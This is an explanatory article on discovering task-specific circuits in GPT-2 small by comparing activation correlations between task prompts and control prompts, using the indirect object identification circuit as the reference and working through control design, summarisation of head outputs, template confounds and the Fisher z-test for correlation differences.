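# Finding Task-Specific Circuits in Neural Networks from Differences in Activation Correlations

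## Circuits, components and correlated activations

A neural network that can do many things relies on some of its parts more than others for each task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation a trained network performs, and much of their work goes into finding the parts that matter for one task and the links between them. Together, these parts and links are usually called a circuit. One family of methods looks for circuits using correlations alone. An experimenter runs the network on prompts that call for the task (task prompts) and on prompts that don't (control prompts), and records how active each part is on every prompt. The experimenter then proposes as the circuit those pairs of parts whose activity is more strongly correlated across the task prompts than across the control prompts.

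Researchers have published the separate steps of this procedure, but apparently nobody has yet run the whole sequence on a language model. The procedure's main appeal is that it takes little compute.

### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers, and researchers often study the internals of GPT-2 small, a transformer with 124 million parameters. The model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. These vectors go through twelve layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

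Each layer contains an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention layer has twelve attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to give (how much to "attend") to the current token and each earlier one, reads from the residual stream at those positions, and writes the result at the current position. If $x$ is the stream before an attention layer and $h_j$ is the layer's $j$-th head, the stream afterwards is $x + \sum_j h_j(x)$. The MLP processes each position separately, passing the vector there through a large set of simple units, called neurons, and adding the output to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next.

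A component here is any part whose activity an experimenter records, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a sparse feature. A sparse feature is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, a separate model trained to represent activations using only a few of its many units at a time. A component's activation is its output on a given input. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads each, which gives 144 heads and 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs of heads. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

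### Nodes, edges and circuits

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced circuits in work on image networks. It defines a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them, where a feature is a direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a curve. Work on language models mostly uses a coarser version. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the terms in its computation, such as attention heads and neurons, and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour.

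The number of nodes and edges depends on how finely one divides the model. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) used a graph of GPT-2 small with about 32,000 edges, and its search kept 68 of them for the task of continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Many edges in the graph skip layers. Each head's output stays in the sum that later layers receive, so a head in layer 9 can directly use the output of a head in layer 2.

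Edges of this sort run from an earlier component to a later one and represent a real path of influence. An edge in a correlation method is only a proposed link between two components. It has no direction, and it may connect two components even if neither affects the other.

### The indirect object identification circuit

To judge a cheap method one needs a task where somebody has already found the circuit by more expensive means. The best-known case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues tried GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of this form, and it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 on average. (A stricter test, in which the first word the model produces has to be the right name, gives a lower figure: 79.7% on the 300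 prompts of Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*.)

A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Working backwards from the output, Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 heads that does roughly this.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | copy information about the first "John" to the next token |
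| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | at the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | signal the same repeat, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | at the last token, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | at the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
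| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

This circuit is a good reference for scoring new methods, but it is incomplete. With the other attention heads switched off and the MLPs left running, it keeps 87% of the model's logit difference. It does not explain what the MLPs contribute, although the model cannot do the task without them. Wang and colleagues describe their choice of eight backup heads as arbitrary; they took the heads outside the other classes whose effect exceeded 2%. A deliberate search also found sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model very differently, so the model must do part of the task in a way the circuit does not capture. If a correlation method proposes a pair of heads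 outside the 26, it may have made a mistake, or it may have found something that the reference circuit lacks.

### What interventions cost

Wang and colleagues found these heads by intervening on the model. The least selective intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to an average. They preferred the average, since zero is arbitrary and later components may depend on the output having its usual value. Activation patching is more selective and replaces the component's output with its output on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving an activation, and inserting it while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the prediction shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark.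 Patching preserves whatever the two prompts have in common, such as being English sentences about a location, whereas ablation disturbs that shared information too.

Each of these measurements needs its own run of the model. Patching 144 heads one at a time on 300 prompts takes 43,200 runs. There are 9,504 pairs of heads to test, excluding pairs in the same layer, which cannot feed each other. Testing each pair just once per prompt would take about 2.85 million runs. Correlations need 300 runs on the task prompts and another 300 on the controls, after which the correlation for every pair can be calculated from the saved activations. Moghadasi and Ghaderi recorded 24,576 sparse features of GPT-2 small on their 300 prompts in about ten minutes on a laptop.

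That comparison overstates the advantage of correlations, because patching can also be approximated with little compute. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient of the output score with respect to that activation. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) estimates the effects for all edges at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. On one small model, these estimates agreed only weakly with exact patching ($R^2 = 0.27$), but on average they recovered known circuits better than an automated search with exact patching did. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two ways in which attribution patching misses important components and proposes fixes. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026)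 cuts the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual recall task, using corrections learned from a limited number of exact patches.

So computing correlations takes thousands of times less compute than exact patching of pairs, but only slightly less than the gradient shortcut. It also requires neither a gradient nor a score for the output. But it involves no intervention, and a correlation by itself is no evidence that the model uses the link.

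### Correlation, and why it needs a control

Let $a_{i,p}$ be the activation of component $i$ on prompt $p$, reduced to a single number, and let $\bar{a}_i$ be its average over all $n$ prompts. The Pearson correlation of components $i$ and $j$ is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{p=1}^{n} (a_{i,p} - \bar{a}_i)(a_{j,p} - \bar{a}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{p=1}^{n} (a_{i,p} - \bar{a}_i)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{p=1}^{n} (a_{j,p} - \bar{a}_j)^2}}$$

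For each prompt, the numerator multiplies the two components' deviations from their own average activations, then adds up these products across prompts. The sum is large when the components tend to be high on the same prompts and low on the same prompts. The denominator rescales the sum to lie between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means that the two activations fall exactly on a rising straight line, −1 means that they fall exactly on a falling one, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Swapping $i$ and $j$ doesn't change the correlation, so a correlational edge has no direction.

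Over 500 samples, Wang and colleagues found a correlation above 0.81 between how strongly a name mover head attends to a name and how strongly it writes that name towards the output.

A high correlation between two heads on IOI prompts is poor evidence that they work together on IOI, because many components have correlated activations on any text. Heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, and heads in later layers read a sum that contains much of the same information. Sentence length or the choice of template can raise or lower the activations of dozens of heads at once.

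The 300 prompts of Moghadasi and Ghaderi rotate through eight objects, and 45 of the prompts mention "the keys". One sparse feature is almost inactive except on those 45. Any two components that respond to the word "keys" will correlate across the 300 prompts, even if neither is involved in finding the right name.

This is what the control prompts are for. If they mention the same objects in the same proportions, the correlation due to "the keys" should turn up in both sets, and subtraction removes it. The quantity of interest is the correlation difference,

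$$\Delta_{ij} = r_{ij}^{\text{task}} - r_{ij}^{\text{control}}$$

IOI has a natural control. Wang and colleagues built sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", keeping the grammar but removing the repeated name, so there is no single right answer. (They used these sentences for ablation and patching, not for correlations.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that heads 9.9 and 10.0 correlate at 0.85 on the task prompts and 0.82 on the controls, while heads 8.6 and 9.9 correlate at 0.62 and 0.10. The first pair correlates more strongly on the task prompts, but its correlation is only 0.03 higher there than on the controls, compared with 0.52 for the second pair. Only the second pair looks specific to the task, provided a test statistic shows that 0.52 is more than sampling noise.

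The subtraction also removes some correlations that come from the circuit. Previous token heads belong to the circuit, but they attend to the previous token on any text, including strings of random tokens. The correlations this produces therefore appear on the control prompts too, and cancel in $\Delta_{ij}$.

### A change in activity and a change in correlation

Comparing correlations between conditions is older than language models. Neuroscientists have long studied how functional connectivity, the statistical link between the activity of two brain regions, changes with the task a person is doing. Genomics researchers similarly study differential co-expression, in which the activity of two genes rises and falls together across samples of, for example, diseased tissue but not healthy tissue.

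Both fields also had to separate this from the more obvious question of which regions or genes become more active. For *Explicitly Linking Regional Activation and Function Connectivity*, Murphy, Gu and colleagues (2016) scanned twenty people over six weeks as they practised sequences of key presses. They compared the change in each region's activity with the connectivity among 112 regions. They measured connectivity by coherence, which is related to correlation and applies to signals that vary over time, and they subtracted no control condition. The two measurements matched least in the people who learned fastest, which suggests that neither can replace the other.

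In a network it is easy to see how they come apart. Take two pairs of heads and four prompts of each kind, again with invented numbers:

| Pair | Prompts | First head | Second head | Averages | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | control | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.6 |
| A and B | task | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6, 5, 8, 7 | 6.5 and 6.5 | 0.6 |
| C and D | control | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.0 |
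| C and D | task | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.8 |

Heads A and B become much more active on the task, but their correlation does not change because every value rises by 4. Heads C and D take the same values in both conditions, so comparing their averages shows no difference. But the values of C and D are paired differently on the task, which raises their correlation from 0 to 0.8.

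A method based on correlation differences will therefore select C and D but not A and B. This can miss important components, because a head that switches on for the task and then does the same thing on every task prompt has no variation to correlate with anything. But a shift in average activation is not reliable evidence of importance either. The feature that responds to "the keys" averaged 10.28 on the prompts where GPT-2 small failed and 0.18 where it succeeded. This was the largest standardised gap of all 24,576 features, yet ablating the feature did not repair the failures.

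## Choosing the prompts and recording the activations

A correlation difference reflects all differences between the task prompts and the control prompts, including those unrelated to the task. The choice of controls therefore largely determines what one can conclude from a selected pair of components. The experimenter also has to choose where in the network to record and how to convert a component's output, often a vector of hundreds of numbers, into a form that can be correlated.

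### Four kinds of control

For indirect object identification (IOI), the options look like this:

| Control | Example | What differs from the IOI prompts | What stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random web text | any passage from a web page | nearly everything: names, grammar, length, subject | ordinary English |
| Another task | "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" | no names, no repeated name, a number as the answer | a short template with few sensible continuations |
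| Same template, cue removed | "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to" | no repeated name, a third name, no single right answer | grammar, place, object, length |
| Failed trials | IOI prompts that the model gets wrong | the outcome, and whatever made those prompts hard | the task |

Web text is the easiest control to collect, but it is the hardest to interpret because subtracting its correlations can hide links that belong to the task as well as remove links that appear on English text in general. Some web passages repeat a name and others don't, so the activations of a head that detects repeats and a head that reacts to repeats will rise and fall together across web text. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so the two heads vary less there. Their correlation difference could therefore be negative even though the model uses the link on every IOI prompt.

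An early experiment with loosely matched controls used a design from brain imaging, where volunteers alternate between blocks of a task and blocks of something else. Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues (2023), in *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks*, used this design on Galactica-125M, a small language model from Meta. They had ChatGPT write 100 short prompts on each of five fields, such as pathology and political science, plus sets of prompts on other topics. Each experiment alternated eleven "off" blocks with ten "on" blocks. Each block was a single prompt, from which the model generated up to ten tokens. For every token they saved 259,744 output values across the network, and they called a value active if it differed between on and off blocks at p = 0.0001 after correcting for the number of tests. They ran seven experiments, five times each with new prompts. Two of the seven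 used random topics or random words as the "task".

The active sets for medical imaging and pathology overlapped the most. Nencka and colleagues held out one run and could identify all five fields in it by checking which previously active values were active again. But prompts about pathology contain different words from prompts about other fields, so vocabulary alone could explain these results. The statistical analysis is also lenient, because the model fitted to each series treats up to ten tokens from the same prompt as separate observations.

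When the control is another task, the experimenter has to decide how specific "task-specific" should be. Several IOI heads have more general functions. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on random tokens repeated in the same order, and found that induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five heads that attended most strongly to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. Most of the name mover heads also helped predict the next token on these sequences. An experimenter who used these sequences as controls might see much of the IOI circuit cancel, while one who used sentences about the length of wars probably would not. Both results would be valid, because the repeated sequences control for copying from a repeated pattern and the war sentences control for completing a template.

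Removing the cue from the same template gives the tightest comparison. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, built controls of this kind for three tasks, with 250 task prompts and 250 controls for each and the same number of tokens in all of them. For IOI they too used three-name sentences. For a task about years, where "The AI war lasted from 2024 to 20" calls for a later year, the control ends in "19", which no later year can complete. (They compared sparse codes of head outputs, not correlations.)

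Even the three-name control both removes a repetition and adds a person. It also leaves part of the circuit active. When Wang and colleagues replaced the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers with its value on three-name sentences, the name movers attended more to the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. They were still attending to names, so correlations between name movers may cancel in the subtraction.

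Two prompt sets that Wang and colleagues built for another purpose avoid the extra person. In the first, a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" comes between one that sends John and Mary to the store and one in which John gives something away. Both names now occur twice, so repetition no longer identifies the answer, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. In the second, the middle sentence is about John, and the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time. Using the second set as task prompts and the first as controls would keep two names and three sentences in both. However, on the first set the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which the published circuit doesn't cover.

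### Failed trials as the control

Comparing prompts the model fails with prompts it solves has the apparent advantage that every prompt calls for the same task. Moghadasi and Ghaderi did this in their 2026 audit of GPT-2 small, which failed 61 of their 300 IOI prompts. They averaged each sparse feature of the residual stream entering layer 8 over the last three tokens, then compared its mean on failures with its mean on successes. After correction for multiple tests, 146 features differed significantly, and 105 had means more than 0.8 standard deviations apart.

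Most of this came from one object, "the keys". The model failed 42 of the 45 prompts that mention the keys and only 19 of the other 255. Without the keys prompts, only five features remained significant, though the test had much less power with just 19 failures left. The result also depended on which prompts were drawn. Across five random seeds, the model failed between 75% and 93% of the keys prompts, but the feature that topped the original list came first only once.

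This audit and the Galactica study both compare the activity levels of individual components, not correlations between them. They are therefore precedents for choosing the prompts and recording the activations, but not for the rest of the method.

Computing correlations separately on successes and failures would raise a further problem, because sorting prompts by outcome can by itself create a difference between the correlations. Suppose two components have independent, normally distributed activations with equal variance, and the model succeeds whenever their sum exceeds a cutoff that 80% of prompts pass. Among the successes, a low value of one component requires a higher value of the other, which gives a correlation of −0.26. Among the failures, the restriction is tighter and the correlation is −0.64. The difference is 0.38, even though the components are independent over the full set of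 prompts. Failed trials are better suited to learning what distinguishes hard prompts than to finding edges.

### Which components, and at which token

Dividing the model into finer components gives more pairs to compare. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads. Adding the twelve MLP layers as single components brings this to 12,090, but treating all 36,864 MLP neurons separately gives about 679 million pairs, and the 24,576 features of the audit give about 302 million. Recording only heads keeps the number of pairs manageable but leaves out any link that runs through an MLP. People can often tell what sparse features respond to, but these features don't necessarily contain more information. Moghadasi and Ghaderi could predict failure just as well from the 768 raw numbers of the residual stream as from the 100 strongest features.

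The choice of token position matters because different heads can contribute to the task at different positions. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and the S-inhibition heads act at the final "to". An experimenter who records every head only at the last token will miss the duplicate token head activations that matter for IOI. To see the link between head 3.0 and head 8.6, the experimenter has to record 3.0 at the second "John" and 8.6 at "to".

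Averaging over positions avoids having to choose one, and O'Neill and Bui did this with head outputs. But the example sentence has 14 tokens, so if a head matters at only one of them, its output there makes up a fourteenth of the average, and the rest comes from other positions. Averaging over the last three tokens, as in the failure audit, keeps more of the signal at the end of the sentence but leaves out the second "John".

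One could also treat each head at each position as a separate component, which gives 2,016 components and about two million pairs for this sentence. Wang and colleagues count their circuit as 1.1% of all such combinations of head and position, so most of the added pairs would have nothing to do with the task. Positions must also line up across prompts. Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that are one token long, which keeps positions fixed within a template, but the fifth token may be a verb in one template and a name in another. Across templates, it makes more sense to align positions by role (first "John", second "John", last token) than by token number.

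### From a vector to a number

At each position, a head in GPT-2 small adds a vector of 768 numbers to the residual stream. Pearson correlation needs one number per prompt, so the experimenter has to discard most of this information.

The simplest summary of a head's output vector is its norm, or length, which measures the size of the output but discards its direction. Suppose a head's output is two-dimensional and equals (3, 4), (5, 0) and (0, 5) on three prompts. The norm is 5 each time, so it has no variation to correlate with anything, even though the output changes direction.

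A projection measures how far an output $h$ points in a chosen direction $u$. It equals $u^\top h$, with $u$ scaled to length one. With $u$ along the first axis, the same three outputs become 3, 5 and 0. For a name mover, a natural choice of $u$ is the direction that raises the logit of the correct name, so $u$ has to change when the name does. The projection discards everything the head writes in other directions. The S-inhibition heads affect the answer by steering the name movers' attention, so a projection onto the name direction would miss most of what they do. Choosing $u$ also requires a hypothesis about the task, which makes the method somewhat less appealing as a way to find the circuit.

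Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, avoided the need for such a hypothesis by summarizing each head with the largest attention weight it gives to any token from a single query position. He rejected three alternatives: the entropy of the attention weights, the attention to a fixed target such as the first token, and the norm of the output. The largest weight shows how focused the head is, but not which token it attends to. A name mover that gives 0.6 of its attention to "Mary" gets the same value as one that gives 0.6 to "John", and a head that puts nearly all its attention on the first token scores high on every prompt.

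How sharply a head attends also doesn't reliably show whether the model uses it. Xu followed models through training and found previous token heads that had a sharp attention pattern at one checkpoint, although removing them did no particular damage. In two models, heads that attend to the first token mattered about two billion training tokens before their attention pattern appeared.

Xu then reduced each head's value further, to +1 on prompts where it exceeded the head's median and −1 on the rest. This stops a few extreme prompts from dominating, but it shrinks correlations. If two activations are jointly normal with correlation $r$, their ±1 versions correlate at $(2/\pi)\arcsin r$, so 0.5 becomes 0.33. To compute a correlation difference, one would also have to take the medians separately for task and control prompts. Otherwise a head that is more active on the task would be +1 on nearly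 every task prompt.

The alternative is to keep the vectors and use canonical correlation. If $x$ and $y$ are the output vectors of two heads, this looks for the direction in each that makes their projections correlate most strongly:

$$\rho = \max_{u,\,v}\ \operatorname{corr}(u^\top x,\ v^\top y)$$

The method finds the directions $u$ and $v$ from the data, but the freedom to choose them also lets it find strong correlations in noise. A head's output in GPT-2 small varies in only 64 dimensions, since the head computes it from 64 numbers. Even so, with 300 prompts and two heads whose outputs are independent noise, the largest canonical correlation is about 0.8. Task and control would both have this high baseline, leaving little room for a difference between them. Reducing each head's output to its five main directions of variation first lowers the noise value to about 0.2. Fitting $u$ and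 $v$ on half the prompts and measuring the correlation on the other half removes the inflation.

Canonical correlation loses the sign of the relation, because flipping $u$ flips the correlation. It also ignores scale, so the best direction may be one along which the head writes almost nothing. If the experimenter fits the directions separately on task and control prompts, the two correlations may describe different parts of the heads' outputs.

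### When templates create the correlation

Even with well-chosen components and positions, mixing templates can produce a correlation between two unrelated components. Suppose half the prompts use one template and half use another. Within each template, the two components vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, but both average 0 on the first template and 2 on the second, perhaps because the second is longer.

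Over all prompts both averages are 1. Each component's variance is its variance within a template plus the variance of the template averages around 1, which is 1 + 1 = 2. The covariance within templates is zero, but the template averages always sit on the same side of 1, both below or both above, so they add a covariance of 1. The pooled correlation is therefore

$$r = \frac{0 + 1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

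More generally, if a share $\pi$ of the prompts uses the second template and both averages differ by $\delta$ standard deviations, two components that are independent within templates correlate at

$$r = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta^2}{1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta^2}$$

Any feature of the prompts can produce correlations in the same way as the template. The keys prompts made up 15% of the failure audit, and at that share, a gap of five standard deviations between activations on those prompts and on the rest gives a correlation of 0.76.

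Control prompts help if they contain the same templates in the same proportions and the components respond to them in the same way. If the controls use only one template, their correlation is 0 and the correlation difference is the full 0.5. Even with matched templates, the correlation can differ without any change in the link between the components. For example, if both components have twice the standard deviation within each template on the controls, the pooled correlation there is 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2, and the difference is 0.3.

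A similar problem occurs in neuroscience, where two brain regions that both respond whenever a task begins will correlate even if they don't interact. Cole, Ito and colleagues measured this effect in *Task activations produce spurious but systematic inflation of task functional connectivity estimates* (2019). They simulated brains of 300 regions, with one group disconnected from the rest, and stimulated regions inside and outside that group at the same times. When they compared the task with rest, 42.58% of the correlations between the disconnected group and the other regions appeared to change, at a threshold that should give 1% false positives. Subtracting each region's average response to the task reduced this to 0.94% when they estimated the shape of the response from the data, but only to 20.34% when they assumed a standard shape.

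Most of that inflation came from the slow blood-flow signal that brain scanners measure. The false positive rate was only 1.99% on the simulated neural activity. A language model has no blood flow, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over. Strong responses also don't always produce high correlations. In *Changes in Task-Related Functional Connectivity across Multiple Spatial Scales*, the regions that responded most to a reading task had an average correlation of only 0.139. But Cole and colleagues also compared a harder and an easier version of a real memory task, which is much closer to a contrast between task and control prompts. There, 28.14% of connections differed between the versions without the subtraction and 2.89% with it, so a control condition alone did not remove the problem.

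The equivalent for prompts is to centre within each template. If prompt $p$ uses template $t(p)$, one replaces each activation by its distance from the component's average on that template,

$$\tilde{a}_{i,p} = a_{i,p} - \bar{a}_{i,\,t(p)}$$

and computes the correlation from the new values, separately for task and control prompts. In the example the covariance falls to 0, and so does the correlation. For several features at once, such as template and object, one can regress the activations on all of them and correlate the residuals. Wang and colleagues took a similar precaution when they removed heads by setting them to an average: they computed the averages within each of their 15 templates, so that grammatical information stayed constant.

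Centring also removes any real link that shows up only between templates, which could matter for IOI. The S-inhibition heads pass on two facts about the repeated name: which name it is and where it first occurred. By patching in altered versions of both, Wang and colleagues found that the logit difference was roughly $2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$. Here $P$ is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and $T$ is coded the same way for the name, with 0 for a random name. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name. But with one-token names, the template and the order of John and Mary determine the position of the first "John". Centring within each combination of template and name order would therefore remove nearly all the variation in the position signal. Centring by template alone keeps that variation, but any two heads that respond to name order for unrelated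 reasons will then also correlate.

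## Computing the difference between two correlations

After recording, the experimenter has two tables of activations, one for the task prompts and one for the controls. Each has a row for every prompt and a column for every component. With 100 prompts of each kind and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, both tables have 100 rows and 144 columns. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Correlate every pair of columns in the task table, which gives a 144 × 144 matrix.
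2. Do the same for the control table.
3. Subtract the control matrix from the task matrix. The entry for heads $i$ and $j$ is the correlation difference $\Delta_{ij}$.
4. Convert each difference into a score that takes account of how much it would vary by chance.

Both matrices are symmetric with ones on the diagonal, so this gives 10,296 scores, one per pair of heads.

In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) carried out the first step on language models but did not subtract a control. They recorded each head's query vector, which helps determine where the head attends, and averaged it over the tokens of each answer. They then used canonical correlations to measure how strongly the heads were related across questions, and kept the strongest pairs as a graph.

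Genomics researchers run all four steps. *DGCA* (McKenzie, Katsyv and colleagues, 2016) presents a software package that runs them on pairs of genes. *A testing-based approach to the discovery of differentially correlated variable sets* (Bodwin, Zhang and Nobel, 2016) presents a method that looks for groups of variables whose average correlation is higher in one condition than in the other. In breast tumour data, the method found 165 genes that correlated more strongly in one tumour subtype than in another. The averages and variances of these genes did not differ unusually between the subtypes, much like those of heads C and D in the invented example earlier.

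### The Fisher transformation

A raw difference of 0.4 can be strong or weak evidence, depending on the two correlations it comes from. If the activations are normally distributed with true correlation $\rho$, the correlation measured over $n$ independent prompts has a standard deviation of about $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 prompts, this is 0.10 when $\rho$ is 0 and 0.019 when $\rho$ is 0.9.

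The usual remedy is to find a function $f$ such that $f(r)$ varies by the same amount whatever $\rho$ is. A smooth function multiplies small deviations by its slope, so the standard deviation of $f(r)$ is about $f'(\rho)(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt{n}$. This no longer depends on $\rho$ if $f'(\rho) = 1/(1-\rho^2)$, and integrating gives

$$f(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = \operatorname{atanh} r$$

Statisticians call this the Fisher transformation, after Fisher (1921), in *On the "Probable Error" of a Coefficient of Correlation*. It barely changes small correlations (0.2 becomes 0.203) but stretches large ones (0.9 becomes 1.47). A closer approximation puts the variance of $\operatorname{atanh} r$ at $1/(n-3)$ instead of $1/n$. The task and control prompts are separate samples, so the variances add, and the score is

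$$z = \frac{\operatorname{atanh} r_1 - \operatorname{atanh} r_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{n_1-3} + \dfrac{1}{n_2-3}}}$$

where $r_1$ and $n_1$ refer to the task prompts and $r_2$ and $n_2$ to the controls. If the true correlations are equal, $z$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution.

Suppose two heads correlate at 0.6 on 100 task prompts and 0.2 on 100 controls. These numbers are invented, as are the others for pairs of heads below. The transformed values are 0.693 and 0.203, which differ by 0.490. The denominator is $\sqrt{2/97} = 0.144$, so $z$ is about 3.4. By chance, about one pair in 1,600 would score at least this far from zero in either direction. That would be six or seven of the 10,296 pairs, so the threshold has to allow for the number of pairs tested.

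Correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 also differ by 0.4, but they give a $z$ of 6.4. We can also use the score to answer the question left open in the first section about two pairs of heads. With 100 prompts in each set, the correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 for heads 9.9 and 10.0 give a $z$ of 0.69, while those of 0.62 and 0.10 for heads 8.6 and 9.9 give 4.35.

The precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller set. Splitting 300 IOI prompts into the 61 that GPT-2 small failed and the 239 it solved gives a denominator of 0.147, the same as two sets of 96 prompts would give.

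(Anyone copying these formulas from the genomics papers should check them first. McKenzie and colleagues print the denominator with a minus sign, which would make it zero for two sets of equal size. Bodwin and colleagues print the transformation with its fraction upside down, which reverses the sign of every score.)

The variance of $1/(n-3)$ does not apply to canonical correlations, because searching for the best directions inflates them. Huang and colleagues apply atanh to their canonical correlations, but to give more weight to strongly related directions, not to test a difference.

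### Rises, falls and reversals

A positive difference doesn't always mean that two components are more strongly linked on the task. Each row below shows a different pair of heads, with 100 prompts in each set. The difference in strength is the difference between the absolute values of the two correlations.

| Task correlation | Control correlation | Signed difference | Difference in strength | $z$ |
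| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −3.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −3.4 |

The pair with correlations of 0.0 and −0.5 scores higher than the pair with 0.6 and 0.2, although the first pair's heads are uncorrelated on the task. *Task-related edge density (TED)* (2015), which describes a method for brain scans, warns that such a pair could be mistaken for a connection involved in the task. Ignoring the signs of the correlations avoids this mistake but hides reversals. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) keeps only the absolute value of each correlation in its graphs of artificial neurons, so a change from −0.5 to 0.5 would not show up. *IRONMAP* (2025), a study of iron in the brains of people with multiple sclerosis, compared correlations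 both with and without their signs to distinguish the two kinds of change.

McKenzie and colleagues keep the signs and sort the pairs into nine combinations, according to whether the correlation in each condition is significantly positive, significantly negative or neither. To find links that are active on the task, one could require both a significant difference and a task correlation that differs significantly from zero. That rule would drop the pair with correlations of 0.0 and −0.5 but keep the pair whose correlation reverses sign.

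The meaning of a negative correlation depends on how the experimenter turned each head's output into a number. With norms, it means one head writes more when the other writes less. With projections, reversing either direction flips the sign. If the experimenter projects the outputs of name movers and negative name movers onto the direction of the correct name, the results will tend to have opposite signs, and a strong negative correlation between them could be a valid edge.

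Some evidence suggests that relations between heads can change sign with the task. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models the same three facts about which of the points A, B and C have arrows between them. They asked either whether a path runs from A through B to C, or whether an arrow runs directly from A to C. They then shifted one head's output up and down and measured how later components responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the effect of one head on a later one was −0.0145 for the path question and 0.0010 for the direct one. These values measure the effect of an intervention, not a correlation, and 0.0010 is so close to zero that the effect mostly disappeared.

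A fall in correlation is harder to interpret than a rise. The two components may have stopped working together, or they may just vary less on the task, as in the earlier case of web-text controls. *Task-evoked activity quenches neural correlations and variability across cortical areas* describes a similar pattern in brains, where both the variability of activity and the correlations between regions fall during tasks. A drop in the correlation between two regions during a task doesn't mean they are irrelevant to it.

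### Shared templates and rare activations

The formula for $z$ requires independent prompts and roughly normal activations. McKenzie and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which 114 of 179,700 pairs had truly changed, and it found those pairs more accurately than two more elaborate methods. But they drew independent samples from a normal distribution, where the formula should work best.

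Prompts built from templates are not independent. In the extreme case, each set of 100 consists of 20 distinct sentences in five nearly identical versions. The formula should then use 20 instead of 100, and the $z$ of 3.4 drops to 1.4. More generally, suppose prompts come in groups of $m$, and a share $c_i$ of the variance of component $i$ comes from differences between groups. For two components that are really uncorrelated, the variance of $r$ grows by a factor of about

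$$1 + (m-1)\,c_i\,c_j$$

If each group has ten members and half of each component's variance lies between groups, the factor is 3.25. The formula then makes $z$ $\sqrt{3.25} \approx 1.8$ times too large, so a reported $z$ of 3.4 should be about 1.9.

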